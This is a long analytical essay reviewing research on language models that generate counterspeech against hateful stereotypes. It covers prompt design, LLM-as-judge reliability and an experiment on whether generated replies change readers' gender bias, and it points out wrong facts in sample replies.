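A prompt can also specify who is speaking. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Command R7B, all from 2024. The first simply asked for a reply to a hateful comment. The second told the model to act as an NGO professional who counters hate speech and to be concise and well-reasoned. The third kept this persona but asked for empathy and compassion.

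The persona made the replies longer, despite the prompt's instruction to be concise. On Multitarget-CONAN, Llama's replies averaged 52 words with the plain prompt, 106 with the persona and 122 with compassion. GPT-4o mini's averaged 72, 89 and 101. The human replies averaged 25 words.

Ngueajio and colleagues measured readability with standard formulas based on word and sentence length. The human replies were readable at about an American ninth-grade level, while most of the models' replies required a college-level reader. The plain persona tended to produce the hardest replies. The compassionate replies were the easiest to read overall despite being the longest, so asking for compassion apparently leads models to write more sentences but simpler ones.

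The effect on tone is less certain because the two programs used to measure it gave conflicting results. With compassion, the share of GPT-4o mini's replies on this corpus that Mistral 7B classified as positive rose from 96% to 99%. The share that DistilBERT, a smaller classifier, labeled positive or very positive fell from 37% to 8%, and most replies became neutral. Both programs labeled fewer replies from all three models as very negative, which is a safer conclusion than the claim that compassion made the replies more positive.

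A hate-speech classifier also flagged fewer compassionate replies than plain ones, for instance 2.2% compared with 5.6% for Command R7B. But it often flagged replies for repeating a stereotype in order to reject it. One reply called the idea that Jews run the world "a harmful and baseless stereotype" and still got a hate score of 0.89 out of 1. Denouncing a stereotype usually requires mentioning it, so a classifier with this flaw will make denouncing look more hateful than it is.

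The published examples suggest that naming a strategy changes the manner of a reply more than its argument. In reply to "Migrants steal our jobs", Llama wrote under all three prompts that migrants fill gaps in the labour market and help the economy. With the compassionate prompt, it first acknowledged that job security is "a concern for many of us", then added, citing unnamed studies, that each migrant's job creates one or two more for locals. The human reply in the corpus made a different and more pointed argument, that migrants can hardly steal jobs when the most they get is a short-term permit.

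Assigning a role can also make a model write in a stereotyped way. Experts deleted repetitive phrases from GPT-4o mini's replies, and Martone and colleagues attribute those phrases to the model's stereotyped representation of fact-checkers and NGO workers. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of the role because each role came with its own documents.

### Putting the name in the prompt

*CrowdCounter* comes closer to isolating the effect of naming the strategy. It paid people to write 3,435 replies to 1,325 abusive Gab posts, assigning each reply one of six types: empathy, humour, questions, warnings, shaming or pointing out contradictions. It then trained two versions of each of four small models on the same replies, one with the type in the prompt and one without.

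The effect on toxicity depended on the type. Asking for a warning lowered the average toxicity score for all four models, by 29% to 65%. Asking for a question raised it for all four, by 19% to 88%. Asking for humour raised it for three and left the fourth unchanged. Questions, like denouncements, may score badly because they often repeat the insult, though *CrowdCounter* didn't test this.

It is harder to tell whether the models followed the instruction. GPT-4, used as a labeller, found the requested type in at least 92% of the replies meant to be warnings and 89% of those meant to be questions, but in at most 17% of those meant to be jokes. For shaming, GPT-4 found the type in 27% to 43% of replies, while a second labeller, Flan-T5, found it in none. The results for warnings and questions are fairly reliable because both scored high with both labellers.

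Lin and colleagues used larger models without training them. Their strategy prompt explains what counterspeech is, names one of the nine strategies, and includes several human replies as examples for the model to imitate. The table compares the plain prompt with the strategy prompt.

| Model | Diversity | Argument score | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.658 → 0.791 | 0.280 → 0.133 | 0.057 → 0.081 |
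| GPT-4o mini | 0.578 → 0.756 | 0.241 → 0.171 | 0.042 → 0.055 |
| GPT-4 | 0.624 → 0.779 | 0.162 → 0.138 | 0.039 → 0.058 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.632 → 0.605 | 0.101 → 0.049 | 0.053 → 0.063 |
| Human replies | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Diversity is higher when a model's replies differ more from one another in meaning. The argument score is a classifier's confidence that a text is an argument, so it doesn't measure how good the reasoning is.

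The three GPT models wrote more varied replies with the strategy prompt, while Llama's became slightly less varied. All four models' replies looked less like arguments and became somewhat more toxic. The GPT models' replies moved closer to the human ones on every measure in the table, as one would expect from models imitating tweets. Lin and colleagues present the gain in diversity as an improvement, but someone who wants to post the replies might not want them to be more toxic and less like arguments.

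These results can't all be attributed to naming the strategy, because the prompts that named it also included examples. For GPT-3.5, however, Lin and colleagues also report results without examples, apparently with the strategy still named.

| Prompt for GPT-3.5 | Diversity | Argument score | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.658 | 0.280 | 0.057 |
| Strategy, no examples | 0.672 | 0.199 | 0.070 |
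| Strategy, five examples | 0.791 | 0.133 | 0.081 |

Without examples, the strategy prompt produced only about a tenth of the gain in diversity, but a little over half of the drop in the argument score and of the rise in toxicity. Even this comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of naming a strategy, because the strategy prompt also adds an explanation of counterspeech.

Instruction-following also partly explains the rise in toxicity, because one of the nine strategies is hostile language. Another is humour and sarcasm. In a further test that added the news headline to the prompt, GPT-3.5's toxicity was 0.127 for hostile language and 0.157 for humour and sarcasm, but only 0.045 for a positive tone. The average would presumably have been lower without the first two strategies.

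They didn't have anyone check whether the replies used the strategy in the prompt. The two ChatGPT studies provide better evidence because their researchers checked the replies themselves, Fraser and colleagues in the 2023 pilot and Nejadgholi and colleagues in 2024. Before any rater saw the replies, Nejadgholi and colleagues rejected at most two of the 20 jokes and two of the 20 critical questions for missing the stereotype or using the wrong strategy. When GPT-4 was given a plain prompt in Lin's study, workers classified only 8.6% of its replies as humour and sarcasm and 3.3% as counter-questions. The studies used different models and messages, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it. Naming a strategy can reliably produce kinds of reply that a model seldom chooses by itself, though it is known to fail for broadening exceptions.

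It is much less clear that naming a strategy keeps other content out of the reply. ChatGPT's empathetic replies in the 2023 pilot usually went on to make another argument, and several replies under other instructions ended with a hashtag against stereotypes. Those prompts also limited the reply to one sentence, which may do more to prevent an unwanted denouncement than naming a different strategy does. None of these studies varied the strategy name and the reply length separately.

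## Prompts that describe the stereotype instead of naming a strategy

A prompt can also describe the stereotype in more detail and let the model choose the strategy. *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, from September 2026, tested this with five small open models in English, Spanish and Italian. The researchers wanted to avoid the generic replies that models tend to write by default, which often do little more than denounce the stereotype. When they added labels describing the stereotype to the prompt, the average rating of the English replies rose from 3.89 to 4.53 out of 5. But the published sample replies also got longer and made more factual claims, some of them wrong, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the description.

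### Labelling the stereotype

The researchers started with 496 hateful messages in English about women, people of colour, migrants, Jews, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people, along with human translations into Spanish and Italian. Three native speakers of each language labelled every message. The majority label was final, and an expert decided cases without one.

| What the annotators labelled | Options, with the number of English messages |
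|---|---|
| Hate | Explicit (434), implicit (41) |
| Stereotype | Explicit (380), implicit (95) |
| Scope of the generalisation | Majority (339), essentialist (89), universal (47) |
| Type of trait (sometimes more than one) | Existential or cultural threat (172), biological or physical discredit (117), moral or criminal threat (113), intellectual inferiority (88), economic drain (75), cultural backwardness (24) |

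"All women are shallow" would count as universal because it allows no exceptions. "Women are shallow by nature" would be essentialist because it presents the trait as inborn or fixed. The majority label covers claims about most members of a group and plain generics such as "Women are shallow".

Grouping generics with claims about most members of a group is awkward because a statistic that refutes a claim about most members may not refute the generic, as in the Democrats example. Knowing which kind of claim a message makes would help a model answer with facts, but this label doesn't distinguish them. It also applies to 71% of the English messages, so most prompts contain the same scope.

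The annotators agreed well on scope, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.77 and 0.92, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed less on whether a message contained a stereotype (0.54 to 0.68). Implicit hate is the least consistent label across languages. Annotators found it in 41 English messages, 167 Spanish ones and 73 Italian ones, although the messages were translations of the same texts. The prompts use only the other three labels.

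The researchers also paired each message with the statement it implies, written in the same form as Mun's formula. A small language model extracted the statements, and two people corrected them.

### What the prompt asks for

All the prompts introduce the model as an assistant "specialized in counter-speech against stereotypes" and ask for a reply that directly challenges the message. The four conditions differ in the information they supply:

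- A gives only the hateful message.
- B adds the implied statement.
- C gives the message and the three labels, without the implied statement.
- D gives all of it.

The full prompt lists the possible labels but doesn't define them or explain how to answer each one. An instruction such as "If the scope is universal, name an exception" would have amounted to naming a strategy. The only output rules are to write nothing but the reply, to use the right language, and not to repeat the hateful message. The model therefore has to choose how to answer, for example, an essentialist claim about criminality.

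The prompt also doesn't specify a length. The software cut replies off at 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a reply could run to well over 200 words.

### What the raters preferred

Three native speakers of each language, all in their twenties, evaluated replies to 25 messages. All the replies came from Ministral 3 8B, the model that had scored best in the automatic tests. For each message, each person compared the four replies, rated them on six five-point scales and chose a favourite.

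| Condition | English: rating | Votes | Spanish: rating | Votes | Italian: rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: message only | 3.89 | 6 | 3.57 | 3 | 3.82 | 2 |
| B: with implied statement | 3.64 | 2 | 3.60 | 8 | 3.56 | 0 |
| C: with labels | 4.53 | 25 | 4.43 | 31 | 4.21 | 15 |
| D: with both | 4.63 | 42 | 4.34 | 33 | 4.68 | 58 |

Replies written with the labels got 204 of the 225 votes, and their lead in the ratings is too large to be explained by a small sample.

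The implied statement by itself lowered the ratings by about a quarter of a point in English and Italian and had no effect in Spanish. Adding it to the labels helped a lot in Italian, but with only 25 messages, the changes in English (up 0.10) and Spanish (down 0.09) could easily be chance. The raters still preferred D to C in English by 42 votes to 25, so the average may not reflect something they liked about D.

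The poor result for condition B is surprising, because an implied statement should make it easier to see what to argue against. Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) had found it somewhat useful in *Is Safer Better?*. They gave an older model, Mistral 7B, arguments from posts on a white supremacist forum and asked for at most two sentences, "focusing only on the following part", which was the implied statement. Compared with a prompt that had no focus, relevance rose from 3.50 to 3.87 out of 5 and cogency, or strength of argument, rose from 3.18 to 3.38, but these differences were not statistically significant.

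Bonaldi and colleagues generated half of their replies with a version of the prompt that included safety instructions, such as to avoid harmful or negative content. With those instructions, focusing on the implied statement raised cogency from 2.78 to 3.27. Without them, the focus made no real difference (3.53 and 3.48). Perhaps it mainly helps a model that would otherwise end up calling for a more just society.

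Condition B gave the model the implied statement without telling it to focus on that statement. That may be why it failed, though the two studies also used different models, messages and lengths. Telling the model to focus on the statement still leaves the choice of strategy open, so the newer study could have included this instruction without changing its research question.

### Contradicting the message

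The researchers also ran the replies through a classifier that estimates how likely one text is to contradict another. The table gives the average probability that an English reply contradicts the hateful message.

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

With the labels, Llama and EuroLLM opposed the message much more openly. Ministral already did so without them, and its score rose only from 0.52 to 0.59 between A and C. The raters still saw a big improvement in Ministral's replies, so they can't have been rewarding mainly open contradiction. Open contradiction also isn't obviously desirable, since flat denial did worse than a narrower correction in the experiments with children.

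Ministral's low score in condition B does match the raters' dislike of those replies. One reply answers an insult aimed at women who want abortions with general statements about bodily autonomy and never mentions the insult. The implied statement in that case was "women must bear children", which may have drawn the model away from what the speaker wrote.

### One message under four prompts

Another message in the set begins "I cannot stand women complaining about work discrimination" and adds that women are now legally allowed to work. The annotators labelled the stereotype as implicit, its scope as "majority" and its trait type as "economic drain". The implied statement is "women shouldn't work". The table paraphrases Ministral's four English replies and lists the scores out of 5 that other language models gave them.

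| Condition | Words | Reply | Factuality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | Legal rights haven't ended wage gaps, unequal promotions or harassment | 3.67 | 4.44 |
| B | 49 | Outdated norms keep discrimination alive, and objecting to it is a demand for dignity | 3.00 | 4.44 |
| C | 116 | Most women still face barriers such as pay gaps and biased hiring, and the "real drain" is the cost of discrimination | 3.67 | 4.56 |
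| D | 232 | Women's work helps economies grow, women reinvest 90% of what they earn, and the "real drain" comes from excluding them | 4.67 | 4.94 |

The word "drain" comes from the label. The speaker never claimed that women cost the economy anything, but both replies written with the labels argue against that idea. The message about abortion is labeled "universal" and "moral or criminal threat." Reply D also follows the labels, calling the message a "universal" claim that women who choose abortion are immoral or criminal, although it contains only a crude insult.

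The model clearly used the labels, but partly by repeating them. Repeating a label gives the reply a definite claim to counter, which probably makes the reply look more specific. It can also expose bystanders to an accusation that nobody had made.

Another problem with Reply D is that it mostly argues that women should work, which the speaker hadn't explicitly disputed, and barely addresses the complaint about discrimination. The judges still gave it 5 out of 5 for specificity, which is supposed to measure whether a reply addresses the message's topic, target group and claim.

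### Longer replies

*Deconstructing Stereotypes* doesn't report average reply lengths, but its English replies to the message about abortion are 85, 51, 166 and 234 words long in conditions A, B, C and D. In this example and the one above, B's reply is the shortest, followed by A, C and D. The English ratings rise in the same order.

Two examples can't show that length caused the ratings, but longer replies are likely to score higher on two of the six scales. Factuality scores rise with the number of specific facts, and cogency depends partly on the number of arguments. Together, these scales account for just over 60% of the English gain from A to C. The raters also thought the replies with labels would be more effective (4.33, up from 3.37). That scale doesn't involve counting, but a long, detailed reply may look as if more work went into it.

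In at least one sample, the judges scored a shorter reply higher. In English translation, the Italian reply about work discrimination has 82 words in condition C and 114 in A, but it scored 5.00 in C and 4.72 in A. Labels may therefore improve a reply without lengthening it. Limiting replies in all four conditions to two sentences, as Bonaldi and colleagues did, would show how much of the gain remains. The replies would also be closer to what people post, since few bystanders will read a 230-word response to an insult.

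### Facts that nobody checked

The factuality scale has a misleading name, because the study defines it as the number of specific facts in a reply. The judges' instructions also mention correctness, but the judges had no sources or web search to check it. They could give a 4 or 5 only to replies with at least two very specific facts, so a cautious reply with one true statement could score no higher than 3.

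Some of the high-scoring facts are wrong. The claim that women reinvest 90% of their earnings in their families and communities, which contributed to reply D's score of 4.67, is a version of a well-known figure that has no source. Moeller (2019) tried to trace the figure in *The Ghost Statistic that Haunts Women’s Empowerment*. The US State Department cited the World Bank, the World Economic Forum cited the Nike Foundation, and the Nike Foundation cited no study. A World Bank spokesperson told Moeller that no source existed and called the figure a "zombie" statistic. Stanford Graduate School of Education's *The problem with “ghost statistics”* describes it as "oft-cited but inaccurate".

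The Spanish reply in condition D credits the World Bank with an estimate that giving women full access to employment could raise global GDP by up to 26%. The figure actually comes from McKinsey Global Institute's *The power of parity*, which gives it for a scenario in which women play the same role in labour markets as men. The judges gave this reply 4.33 for factuality.

The English reply about abortion in condition C also scored 4.33. It states that the overwhelming majority of abortions are medically necessary, often because of rape, fetal abnormalities or a threat to the woman's life. *English- and Spanish-speaking U.S. adults’ perceptions of the most common reasons for abortion* cites two surveys of American patients in which 13% to 14% gave the health of the fetus as a reason and 8% to 12% their own health. In *Understanding why women seek abortions in the US* (Biggs, Gould and Foster,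 2013), 954 women at 30 clinics explained their reasons in their own words, and 40% mentioned money, the most common reason. The speaker may well know these figures, and anyone who does can dismiss the whole reply.

These three claims come from the study's own sample replies, so they don't give an error rate, but they show that a reply can score well on this scale with a false or misattributed fact. The labels seem to have pushed Ministral towards counter-facts even though no one asked for them, which carries the same risk that Fraser and colleagues found in ChatGPT's statistics in 2023.

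### Language models as judges

The human ratings cover one model and 25 messages per language. For everything else, the researchers used LLM-as-a-judge scoring, in which a language model reads the message, the reply and a description of each scale, then returns the scores. They averaged the scores from three judges: Qwen 3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. Llama and Ministral had also written some of the replies.

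Conditions C and D scored higher than A and B on these ratings for all eleven combinations of model and language, by 0.53 points on average. The judges' ratings are also the only evidence on implicit stereotypes. Ministral's English average rose from 4.38 in condition A to 4.83 in D for implicit stereotypes, and from 4.61 to 4.89 for explicit ones.

The judges scored generously, although their instructions were to use the full scale and choose the lower score when unsure. Even in condition A, they gave Ministral's English replies 4.56, while the human raters gave their smaller sample 3.89. The alpha values for English also show weak agreement on individual replies.

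| Scale | Among human raters | Between humans and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Effectiveness | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Cogency | 0.64 | 0.08 |

The judges agreed most closely with the human raters on factuality, which mostly involves counting. They agreed with them barely more than chance on whether the argument was good.

A larger test from November 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* compared scores from twelve open models, ranging from 7 to 141 billion parameters, with experts' scores for 1,400 replies written by people. The scales were relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and "suitableness", meaning whether someone could post the reply without editing it. Agreement never exceeded 0.19 on a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. For suitableness, no model did better than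 random scoring could.

Four of the twelve models gave every reply the lowest possible score in 47 of their 48 tests. Giving the models scored examples or a list of questions to consider didn't reliably help. The better judges were more useful for ranking, and their scores correlated with the experts' at up to 0.43. The best model reached a kappa of 0.25 when asked which of two replies to the same message was more coherent, and 0.35 when it scored each reply separately and the researchers compared the scores.

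These results may be somewhat too pessimistic for *Deconstructing Stereotypes*. The experts gave 95% of the replies a 1 or 2 for coherence, and kappa tends to be low when scores vary so little. The replies in the September study were machine-written and differed more obviously between conditions. The November study also left out closed models and cites earlier work in which GPT-4 matched experts much better than open models did.

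Averaging over hundreds of replies cancels random errors too, so a judge that is poor on single replies can still rank whole systems fairly well. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2024), in *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation*, found that LLM-based rankings correlate better with human evaluation than traditional measures do. Those measures, which compare a reply with one written by a person, are easy to beat. In their retrieval study, Damo and colleagues found that four of them did not correlate significantly with the ratings of 26 volunteers.

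Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, and models tend to agree with one another more than with experts. The judge that Zubiaga and colleagues used gave higher scores to arguments that cited facts, whether or not the facts were true. A bias like that would especially favour conditions C and D. The judges' scores reasonably support the claim that labels help, because people put the conditions in the same order. But the scores are weak evidence for the size of the gain and no evidence that the facts are right.

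### Which part of the description helped

The three labels (scope, trait type and implicitness of the stereotype) always appear together, so the study can't separate their effects. Trait type may account for most of the effect, since it varies much more between messages than the other two. About 70% of the English messages had the scope label "majority", and 80% had an explicit stereotype.

The study has no condition with shuffled labels, which would be a good check. For example, a message about women's work could come with the labels for a message about Muslims and crime. If the ratings rose anyway, the improvement would be due to a longer and more analytical prompt rather than an accurate description. If the ratings fell, the case for describing the stereotype would be much stronger.

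Its labels also came from people, with three people per message in each language. A platform would need a program to produce them, and mistakes by that program could lead the reply to address the wrong accusation. Stronger models might not need the labels, because they can probably recognise an essentialist claim without help. All five models tested were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

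The study doesn't compare its labels with a named strategy either. A prompt that asked Ministral for counter-facts might have produced much the same replies as condition D, with less preparation.

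## Whether the replies reduce readers' gender bias

High ratings don't show that a reply changes readers' minds, so Kiritchenko and colleagues, the same four researchers who ran both ChatGPT rating studies, showed generated replies to people in the United States and then measured the readers' gender bias. They chose counter-facts and broadening universals, the two strategies their 75 raters had scored highest. Neither significantly reduced bias among the 1,247 participants overall. Counter-facts seemed to lower bias among people over 35 and raise it among younger women, but the evidence for both effects is weak.

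### Four groups of readers

The researchers recruited adults through Prolific and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Everyone read ten short exchanges in the style of social media, each a post and a response. The control group read only exchanges about neutral topics such as travel and pets. The other three groups read five neutral exchanges and five in which the post claimed that women are emotionally unstable, bad at science, unassertive, bad drivers or dependent. These three groups saw the same stereotypes but different responses.

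| Group | Sample post | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "Embracing the great outdoors, one trail at a time." | Hiking is like a journey to a happy place |
| Stereotype | "C'mon, women are just bad at science." | "Taking in all sides of the conversation before forming an opinion." |
| Broadening universals | "Well, women do not drive well." | Driving ability depends on the individual and not on gender, so let's leave stereotypes in the past |
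| Counter-facts | "If you ask me, women are dependent." | Women are 47% of the US labour force and primary or joint breadwinners in 63% of households |

GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. The researchers edited the stereotypes and replies by hand to make them sound more natural, for example by adding "actually". Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with replies from a newer model.

Comparing a reply group with the control group shows whether reading answered stereotypes is better or worse than reading none. But a bystander who sees a stereotype can only answer it or leave it alone, so the right comparison is with the stereotype group, although even there each post got a polite non-answer rather than no reply. All the significant effects of replies that Kiritchenko and colleagues report come from comparisons with the control group.

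After the ten exchanges, participants answered three questions that tested their recall of the topics, and the researchers excluded 20 people who got at least two wrong. They also excluded six who failed a check on the instructions and 23 who responded too fast in the timed test. The remaining participants had probably read the replies more carefully than most people read social media.

### How the timed test works

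The main outcome measure was the Implicit Association Test. According to *Implicit association tests for all* (2026), the test was originally meant to compare how fast people pair targets, such as insects and flowers, with attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant. In the version used here, the targets are male and female first names, and the attributes are words about careers or family.

A word such as "Emily", "Paul", "salary" or "wedding" appears on the screen, and the participant sorts it by pressing one of two keys as quickly as possible. In the stereotypical set-up, female names share a key with family words and male names share the other with career words. In the anti-stereotypical set-up, female names share a key with career words. Someone who associates family more with women than with men should find the second set-up harder and respond more slowly.

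The test has seven blocks. Blocks 1, 2 and 5 are practice, with 14 words each, and only names or only attributes appear. The other four have 28 words each and mix the two. The D-score comes from these four blocks:

1. Discard any response that took longer than 10 seconds.
2. Replace the time for each mistake with the average time for correct answers in that block plus 600 milliseconds. If correct answers averaged 750 milliseconds, a mistake counts as 1,350.
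3. Subtract the average time in block 3 (stereotypical) from the average in block 6 (anti-stereotypical), and divide by the pooled standard deviation of the two blocks, a measure of how much the times vary.
4. Do the same for blocks 4 and 7, then average the two results.

With invented times for one participant, the last two steps look like this:

| Blocks | Stereotypical set-up | Anti-stereotypical set-up | Difference | Standard deviation | Score |
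|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 780 ms | 960 ms | 180 ms | 300 ms | 0.60 |
| 4 and 7 | 720 ms | 840 ms | 120 ms | 300 ms | 0.40 |

The participant's D-score is 0.50, the average of 0.60 and 0.40. Zero would mean equal speed in both set-ups, and a negative score would mean faster responses when female names are paired with careers. For this participant, a fall of 0.1 would mean the gap between the set-ups had shrunk by about 30 milliseconds.

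Kiritchenko and colleagues say that the stereotypical set-up came first. People tend to be slower in whichever set-up comes second, so if nobody got the reverse order, the scores are probably too high in all four groups. The comparison between groups would still be fair. Participants also took the test only once, after reading. Testing them beforehand as well would have let the researchers measure how much each person changed, but it might have revealed what the study was about.

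### Direct questions and a disguised one

Explicit bias is self-reported bias. Participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how strongly they agreed with five statements. Three expressed a stereotype: that women are generally less smart than men, that encouraging boys in athletics is more important than encouraging girls, and that a school should call a sick child's mother rather than the father, even if both have jobs. The other two were that women think just as logically as men and that the participant would be equally comfortable with a female boss. The researchers reversed the scores for those two and averaged all five.

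People may be reluctant to admit to such views, so the researchers also used a list method that hides individual answers. Half of the participants saw four harmless statements, such as "Beer is better than wine", and the other half saw the same four plus "Men are better leaders than women". Participants reported only how many statements they agreed with. If those with the shorter list agreed with 1.9 statements on average and those with the longer list with 2.3, the difference of 0.4 would suggest that 40% agree with the stereotype, without revealing which people do. The researchers used a second list in the same way for "Women are better caretakers than men".

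The method protects privacy but makes the estimate less precise, because people's opinions on beer and Indian food add noise. In the whole sample, about 11% seemed to agree with the statement about leaders and about 42% with the one about caretakers. If people agree with about half of the harmless statements, the margin of error on each figure is about 11 percentage points. The true share who agree with the statement about leaders could therefore be close to zero.

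Kiritchenko and colleagues observe that the lists showed more bias than the sliders, where the average was only 17 out of 100. But the lists also contained different stereotypes. Many people who reject the idea that women are less intelligent may openly agree that women are better caretakers, so the higher figure needn't mean that people privately expressed views they would otherwise hide.

### Bidding to read more

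The researchers also wanted to know whether people would willingly read more such content, since a platform has little commercial reason to post replies that its users dislike. They used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, a standard method in economics for measuring how much a person values something.

Each participant entered the smallest payment they would accept for reading ten more exchanges like the ones they had just seen. A computer then drew a random amount between $0 and $2. If it was at least as high as the payment they had entered, the participant read the exchanges and received the random amount. Otherwise they read no more exchanges and got no bonus.

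Under these rules, people do best by bidding the lowest amount they would accept. Suppose someone would do the reading for $0.80 but bids $1.50 in the hope of earning more. If the computer draws $1.10, they miss a bonus they would have wanted, and if it draws $1.70, they get $1.70, just as they would have with an honest bid. A higher bid therefore suggests that the person finds the reading less pleasant.

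In the main study, people asked for more money to read further counter-stereotypes than to read neutral posts or unchallenged stereotypes. But in a pilot with 184 participants, people who had read broadening universals asked for less than those who had read unchallenged stereotypes. The bids also barely correlated with how much people said they had enjoyed the replies (−0.06). The researchers suspect that the rules confused many participants and call the result inconclusive, which seems right.

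### No overall reduction in bias

The average D-scores after both strategies were similar to or slightly lower than those in the control and stereotype groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The pilot showed a similar trend, but with only about 46 people per group, it adds little evidence.

A non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect. I estimate from the reported p-values that individual D-scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4. With about 310 people per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 0.07. The experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.09, which is a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. Many of the effects that Forscher and colleagues pooled were below 0.3 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed an effect at the lower end of what is ordinary for this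 field.

Kiritchenko and colleagues suggest that five replies were too few and that longer or repeated exposure might do more. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and more replies may not help if the type of reply is the problem. A statistic about women in the workforce is a persuasive appeal, and Forscher and colleagues note that in early research such appeals often changed what people said about their attitudes but had limited impact on implicit measures.

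Such appeals should then have changed the answers to the direct questions, but the four groups' scores were very close. The average was 17 out of 100, which left little room for improvement, and the statements may be too old-fashioned to detect the milder bias that many people still have. Participants also answered these questions late in the session, after they had all taken a test about gender and careers. The two reply groups had also answered a question that mentioned gender stereotypes, so participants could easily guess what the researchers were studying.

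Oddly, the stereotype group had the lowest explicit bias on both the sliders and the lists. The researchers think obvious stereotypes may strike readers as unfair and make them consciously suppress their own bias. They offer a similar explanation for the women in the stereotype group, whose implicit bias was similar to or even lower than that of women who read counter-stereotypes. On this view, a stereotype about women can lead readers to object to it even without a reply.

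If that is true, answering a stereotype would add nothing, which would be a serious problem for the approach. But the differences are too small to tell whether it is true. The slider scores didn't differ significantly between groups, and the researchers report no significance tests for the list scores. Each group had only about 310 people, split between the shorter and longer lists, so even after averaging both lists the margin of error is around 16 percentage points, and about 22 for men alone. The same noise affects the finding that men and older participants showed more bias on the lists after reading broadening universals.

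### Older readers and younger women

The effects looked larger when the researchers divided the participants by gender and by age. They report five significant differences in D-scores between people who read counter-facts and people in the control group, and none for broadening universals.

| Participants | D-score after counter-facts, compared with control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Lower | 0.08 |
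| Everyone over 35 | Lower | 0.01 |
| Women over 35 | Lower | 0.03 |
| Men over 35 | Lower | 0.08 |
| Women 35 or younger | Higher | 0.09 |

Men aged 35 or younger also had lower scores after reading counter-stereotypes, though the difference was not significant. The unusual result is therefore limited to younger women.

Kiritchenko and colleagues never state their threshold for significance, but they call p-values of 0.08 and 0.09 significant, so it must be about 0.1. Only two of the five results meet the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result for younger women isn't one of them. Those two results come from overlapping groups, women over 35 and everyone over 35.

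The number of comparisons makes the problem worse. Two strategies and nine sets of people (everyone, each gender, each age group and the four combinations) allow 18 comparisons with the control group. If the replies had no effect on anyone, a threshold of 0.1 would still produce about two significant results on average. The researchers found five, but these aren't independent, because a chance difference among men over 35 would also affect the results for all men and for everyone over 35. None of the five has a p-value below 0.003, the threshold under a strict correction for 18 comparisons. That correction is too harsh when comparisons overlap so much, but the researchers don't mention any correction.

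The evidence for a difference between older and younger women is stronger, because the two groups contain different people and their scores moved in opposite directions. If both results are about equally precise, a direct test of whether counter-facts affected the two groups differently would give a p-value of roughly 0.006. The study doesn't report such a test, although its conclusion that replies affect different people differently depends on one. The estimated p-value is also weaker evidence than it appears, because this contrast is the most striking of several possible ones and was chosen after seeing the results.

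Chance differences in the control group could fairly easily produce this pattern. If the older women in the control group happened to score high and the younger women low, counter-facts would seem to help older women and harm younger ones. The scores by age are compatible with this. The control group averaged 0.44 among participants aged 35 or younger and 0.51 among older ones. Among the younger participants, all three groups that saw stereotypes scored higher than the control group, whether or not the stereotypes were answered. Among the older participants, the groups that saw either strategy scored lower.

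That last gap had a p-value of 0.12, which isn't significant even at the researchers' own threshold, yet they describe it as an encouraging sign that the younger generation is less biased.

The effect on young women could be real, though. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Rudman and Phelan (2010) in which women read biographies of people in non-traditional roles, such as a female surgeon. Afterwards the women saw themselves less as leaders and were less interested in typically masculine jobs. In another study, Morin-Messabel and colleagues (2017) put a picture on the front of a maths test for fourth-graders. Girls did better when the picture showed a boy boasting about geometry than when it showed a girl boasting about it. Counter-stereotypes can apparently backfire with women and girls, but neither study used written replies or measured how strongly people associate women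 with family.

### What the researchers had planned

Researchers can announce their analysis in advance to avoid reading too much into chance results. The team registered this trial in July 2024, before its planned start in August, as *Countering gender stereotypes on social media* (Fraser and colleagues, 2024). The registration lists the D-score as the only primary outcome, with explicit bias and the bids as secondary outcomes. In the public abstract, the team said it would compare implicit bias between the four groups, and it found no significant difference.

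The public part of *Countering gender stereotypes on social media* doesn't mention splitting participants by age or gender, but the published study describes effects "at the intersection of age and gender" as part of its main goal. The team may have planned these subgroups in the full analysis plan, which isn't public. Until it is, readers should treat the subgroup results as exploratory, meaning a source of ideas to test on new participants.

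I would be particularly cautious about the age boundary. Kiritchenko and colleagues say they chose 35 because it is a common cut-off and close to their sample's median age of 37, but 30 or 40 would also have been reasonable. They could check whether the results hold with a different boundary, or avoid a boundary by testing whether the effect changes steadily with age.

The planned sample was 1,400, or 350 per group, based on an estimate that "sizeable effects" would require 250. Those numbers were for comparing whole groups. Splitting the four groups by two genders and two age ranges leaves fewer than 80 people in a typical subgroup. The D-score for a subgroup that size has a margin of error of about 0.1, and the difference between two subgroups has a larger one. The study recommends tailoring replies to the reader's identity, but a platform that withheld facts from young women on this evidence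 would mostly be responding to random variation.

### A test about careers after posts about driving

The test measured whether people link women with family and men with careers, which is not one of the five stereotypes. Someone could read that women have fewer car accidents, believe it, and still respond faster when "Sarah" and "wedding" share a key. Kiritchenko and colleagues considered this version of the test the best match for their stereotypes, but a closer test exists for at least one of them. *What Is the Implicit Gender-Science Stereotype?* reviews research on the link between men and science, including findings that women with stronger implicit stereotypes did worse in maths and identified less with the subject.

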